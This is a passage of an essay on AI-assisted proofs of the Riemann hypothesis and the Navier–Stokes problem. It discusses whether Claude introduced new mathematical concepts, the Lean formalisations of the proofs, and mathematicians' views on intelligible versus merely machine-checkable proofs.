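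The approach to the hard estimate builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, which involves counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for 20 of them, there are at most 50 solutions.

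Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repetition with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. The number of lifts grows with the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum up to a million would need around 1,000 lifts.

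Alpöge spent months working on the problem with Claude and steered it toward the analogy with Stepanov, though McBurnett quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. If the chain of theta lifts turns out to be an important concept, people will probably still argue about how much of it was already in Alpöge's questions.

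### Looking for a concept in the code

In their first descriptions of the proof, experts stressed how much existing mathematics it uses. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. On the day of the release, Tao wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it seemed to need the full power of the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and symmetric functions.

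In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure the breadth of the Riemann proof. With Claude's help, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. By his measure, the Riemann proof covers 12 fields, more than any of the others, which include the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. When one of its steps uses another, the two belong to different fields 29 percent of the time, also the highest share of the five. Zador, who points out that he is not a mathematician, adds that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell.

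His map supports the claim about breadth, but it could not have detected a new kind of mathematics, because it puts every file into one of 35 existing fields based on the name of the file and the names of the results in it.

On present evidence, the chain of theta lifts is a new combination, since both theta lifts and Stepanov's method were already known. It could become a new defined term if mathematicians keep needing a name for it. It is harder to say this early whether the proof also contains a new kind of object. There might be a useful definition with a meaningless name among the 819,000 uncommented theorems and lemmas.

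Shortening a proof is one way to look for new concepts. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems. Rubinstein reports that it has about 300,000 lines in a readable edition and 76,000 in a compact one, which is less than a two-hundredth the length of the original proof. The original probably lacked many useful definitions, though cutting repetition and finding shorter routes would also have shortened it.

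Reuse is another sign to look for, and Gangloff's test for a new concept depends on it. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had adapted the method to the extended Riemann hypothesis, which concerns more general number systems, and had covered whole families of these systems. The result still assumes three published theorems. The adaptation was fast, but it applied the method to the nearest related problem, whereas entropy became established in mathematics by proving useful far from where it began. A definition that appears in the original code, Sernau's version and Axiom's would be a natural candidate for a concept worth having, and a computer could compare the three versions to find such definitions.

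### OpenAI's autumn proofs

OpenAI announced on 8 September that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's proof shows that the speed can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force pushes the fluid. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, proved that this can happen without an outside force.

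Tao describes the strategy of the November proof as one of those that experts expected. It starts with a computer calculation of a flow that almost repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and then proves that an exact flow of this kind exists close by. Suppose each repetition is half the size of the one before. Under the Navier–Stokes equations it is then twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. If the first takes one second, all of them together take

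1 + ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 4/3 seconds

and by then the speed has doubled infinitely many times. Carrying this out was extremely hard, but the plan already existed. In Boden's terms the proof explores a known conceptual space.

The ideas behind OpenAI's September proof are harder to identify. The company released a manuscript along with Lean code, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two do not correspond, according to Torres's summary of their paper. The Lean proof can still be valid, but someone who studies the manuscript to learn why the theorem is true may be studying a different argument from the one in the Lean code.

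Five days before that announcement, Tao (2026) had warned that a solution generated mainly by AI could contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances". He wrote that engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well, and that a theorem about infinite speeds would not change much for them. He had hoped that people using AI tools would solve the problem in a way that also laid the groundwork for further progress in the field. On this view, the answer mattered less than the methods people would have had to develop to find it.

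OpenAI's October release included a model's argument that rules out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros very close to 1 of the functions that the generalized Riemann hypothesis covers. Alpöge recognized the argument as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, and his own proof with Claude added the multiplicity the next month. This is a small example of one AI proof contributing to another, though a person made the connection.

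### Did the hypothesis need new mathematics?

People who believed that only a new concept could prove the Riemann hypothesis can now say that Claude and Alpöge found one, which would count heavily against both "not yet" and "never". Or they can say that the problem didn't need one, in which case they misjudged this problem but may still be right about models.

Tao's forecast was more careful than the popular version of it. Zador recalls him saying in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had connected. A proof that ties together a dozen fields could make such a connection without a new concept. Tao was clearly wrong about the timing. Five weeks before the release, he said the problem was still beyond AI and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

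In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis argues that for most of history, anyone who solved a big conjecture had almost certainly found a new concept along the way, because people could not complete such a proof without one. Mathematicians could therefore give credit for theorems and trust that new concepts would follow.

Bessis uses his own career as an example. One of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework that made it easy to state, which came down to two definitions. He never submitted the paper. He made his reputation by using one of the definitions to prove a well-known conjecture about reflection groups, and others later included the framework in a 700-page book. He thinks he was a better mathematician when he wrote the definitions than when he used that earlier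 work to prove the conjecture.

Bessis thinks AI breaks the link between theorems and concepts, because a model can prove a theorem without developing the concept behind it. He cites Daniel Litt, who studied AI solutions to the First Proof problems in February. Litt noticed that human authors often invent useful objects and terms while writing a solution, but models "usually just plow ahead". This is direct evidence that models are bad at creating concepts, though the models he studied were much weaker than those of November.

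If Bessis is right, the Riemann proof is much weaker evidence of a new concept than the same proof by a person would have been, though it isn't evidence that Claude didn't create one. His argument also suggests that whether a problem "needs" a concept depends on who is solving it. Names shorten the search for a proof, so a solver that can search much further can do without them for longer. People may have needed new concepts to prove the Riemann hypothesis even if Claude didn't.

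### An answer without an explanation

In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) deny that AI has solved these problems in the full sense. They distinguish two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An *intelligible* proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, explain to one another and use again. Nobody used to be able to produce an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true, but AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. They conclude that OpenAI gave mathematicians an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not a solution, and compare that answer to the "42" that a computer gives to the question of life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

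They don't treat intelligibility as enough either. William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces in the 1970s contained a major insight, but its proofs were so incomplete that critics later argued it had kept others from making progress. A real solution needs both kinds of proof. They also quote the Clay Mathematics Institute as saying that a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem would give understanding as well as certainty. The institute drew up its prize rules before anyone had to choose between understanding and certainty, and Forshaw reports that on 4 December it had still not decided what to do about the Riemann hypothesis.

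After Alpöge's release, De Toffoli and Duede applied the argument to his proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. It is a good argument about what people had gained by late November, but we can learn less from it about what the model did. A concept can be useful before anyone understands it. AlphaZero, for example, was winning games with its chess concepts before grandmasters studied them.

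The argument may also stop applying, since an unintelligible proof can become intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede's second point would still hold if that happened. They write that mathematics was never only about solving problems, because mathematicians also develop concepts and theories, ask new questions and unify separate areas. Models have already done some of this unifying.

### From the first proof to the right one

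Tao calls the work of making a proof intelligible *digestion*. In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, he asked mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, checking and improving proofs. He said the most valuable step comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". New concepts often appear at this stage, because the right proof of a theorem tends to be the one with the right definitions. Simplification can also remove concepts. For example, Lamzouri did without the matrices used in Claude's earlier result on two thirds of the zeros.

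For the Riemann hypothesis this work began within a day, and models did much of it:

| Date | What people and models produced | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 21–22 November | Rubinstein's guide, 164 pages and then 265, which Claude, Codex and Gemini helped write | Reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright |
| 25 November | Sernau's shorter Lean proof | Complete, but still code |
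| By 30 November | Jimmie Adriazola's 73-page account, which Claude drafted under his direction | Lists the steps that it takes on trust |
| 2 December | Holtz's short derivation | Does not derive the arithmetic bound |

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), the last of these, builds on Alpöge's and Sernau's code and on Rubinstein's guide. Holtz derives the hypothesis from an average of a sum over certain primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She then states the remaining estimate in a form that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Mathematicians often restate a problem this way when they suspect that a simple object underlies a long calculation. But like Rubinstein's guide, her paper stops before the part that makes the theorem true.

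Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre at Cambridge on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had predicted that distilling the ideas would take years. The code has shrunk much faster than that suggests, but the shorter version does not yet explain the ideas behind the proof.

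A proof by a person would have been a useful comparison, and one seemed to appear on the same day as Alpöge's release, when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. Some ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo's concepts may differ from Claude's, but his draft doesn't show that they are enough to prove the theorem.

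The episode is better evidence about refereeing. Models helped people find in hours what a careful expert had apparently not settled in months. Explaining seems to be harder for them. Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because models tend to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones. To avoid that, a writer has to know which steps are interesting, and the same judgment would help a model notice that a construction deserves a name. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT are more hopeful. They imagine agents that distill a huge library of machine-found mathematics into something people can read.

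In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) proposes an experiment in using AI to help people understand a proof instead of replacing them. He suggests exploring the arguments against Siegel zeros through a problem that mathematicians solved in the 1960s. The problem concerns number systems built from the square root of a negative number, which rarely have unique factorization into primes. Each such system has a whole number called its discriminant, and exactly nine discriminants give unique factorization, the last of which is −163. For a long time mathematicians could not rule out a tenth.

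If there were a tenth discriminant d, an associated function L would have the value

L(1) = π/√|d|

For −163 this is 0.246. If |d| were a trillion, it would be about 0.000003, which is so close to zero that the function would have to equal zero at some point very near 1. Such a point is called a Siegel zero. An argument against Siegel zeros therefore limits how large a tenth discriminant could be. People already know that there is no tenth, so they can focus on how the argument produces its limit and which of its steps are unnecessary.

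Alpöge expects his proof to become far shorter. According to McBurnett, he thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". Simplifying the proof is therefore a good place to look for a new concept. If a model cut Sernau's 76,000 lines further by introducing a definition, and mathematicians then used that definition on very different problems, it would pass Gangloff's test.
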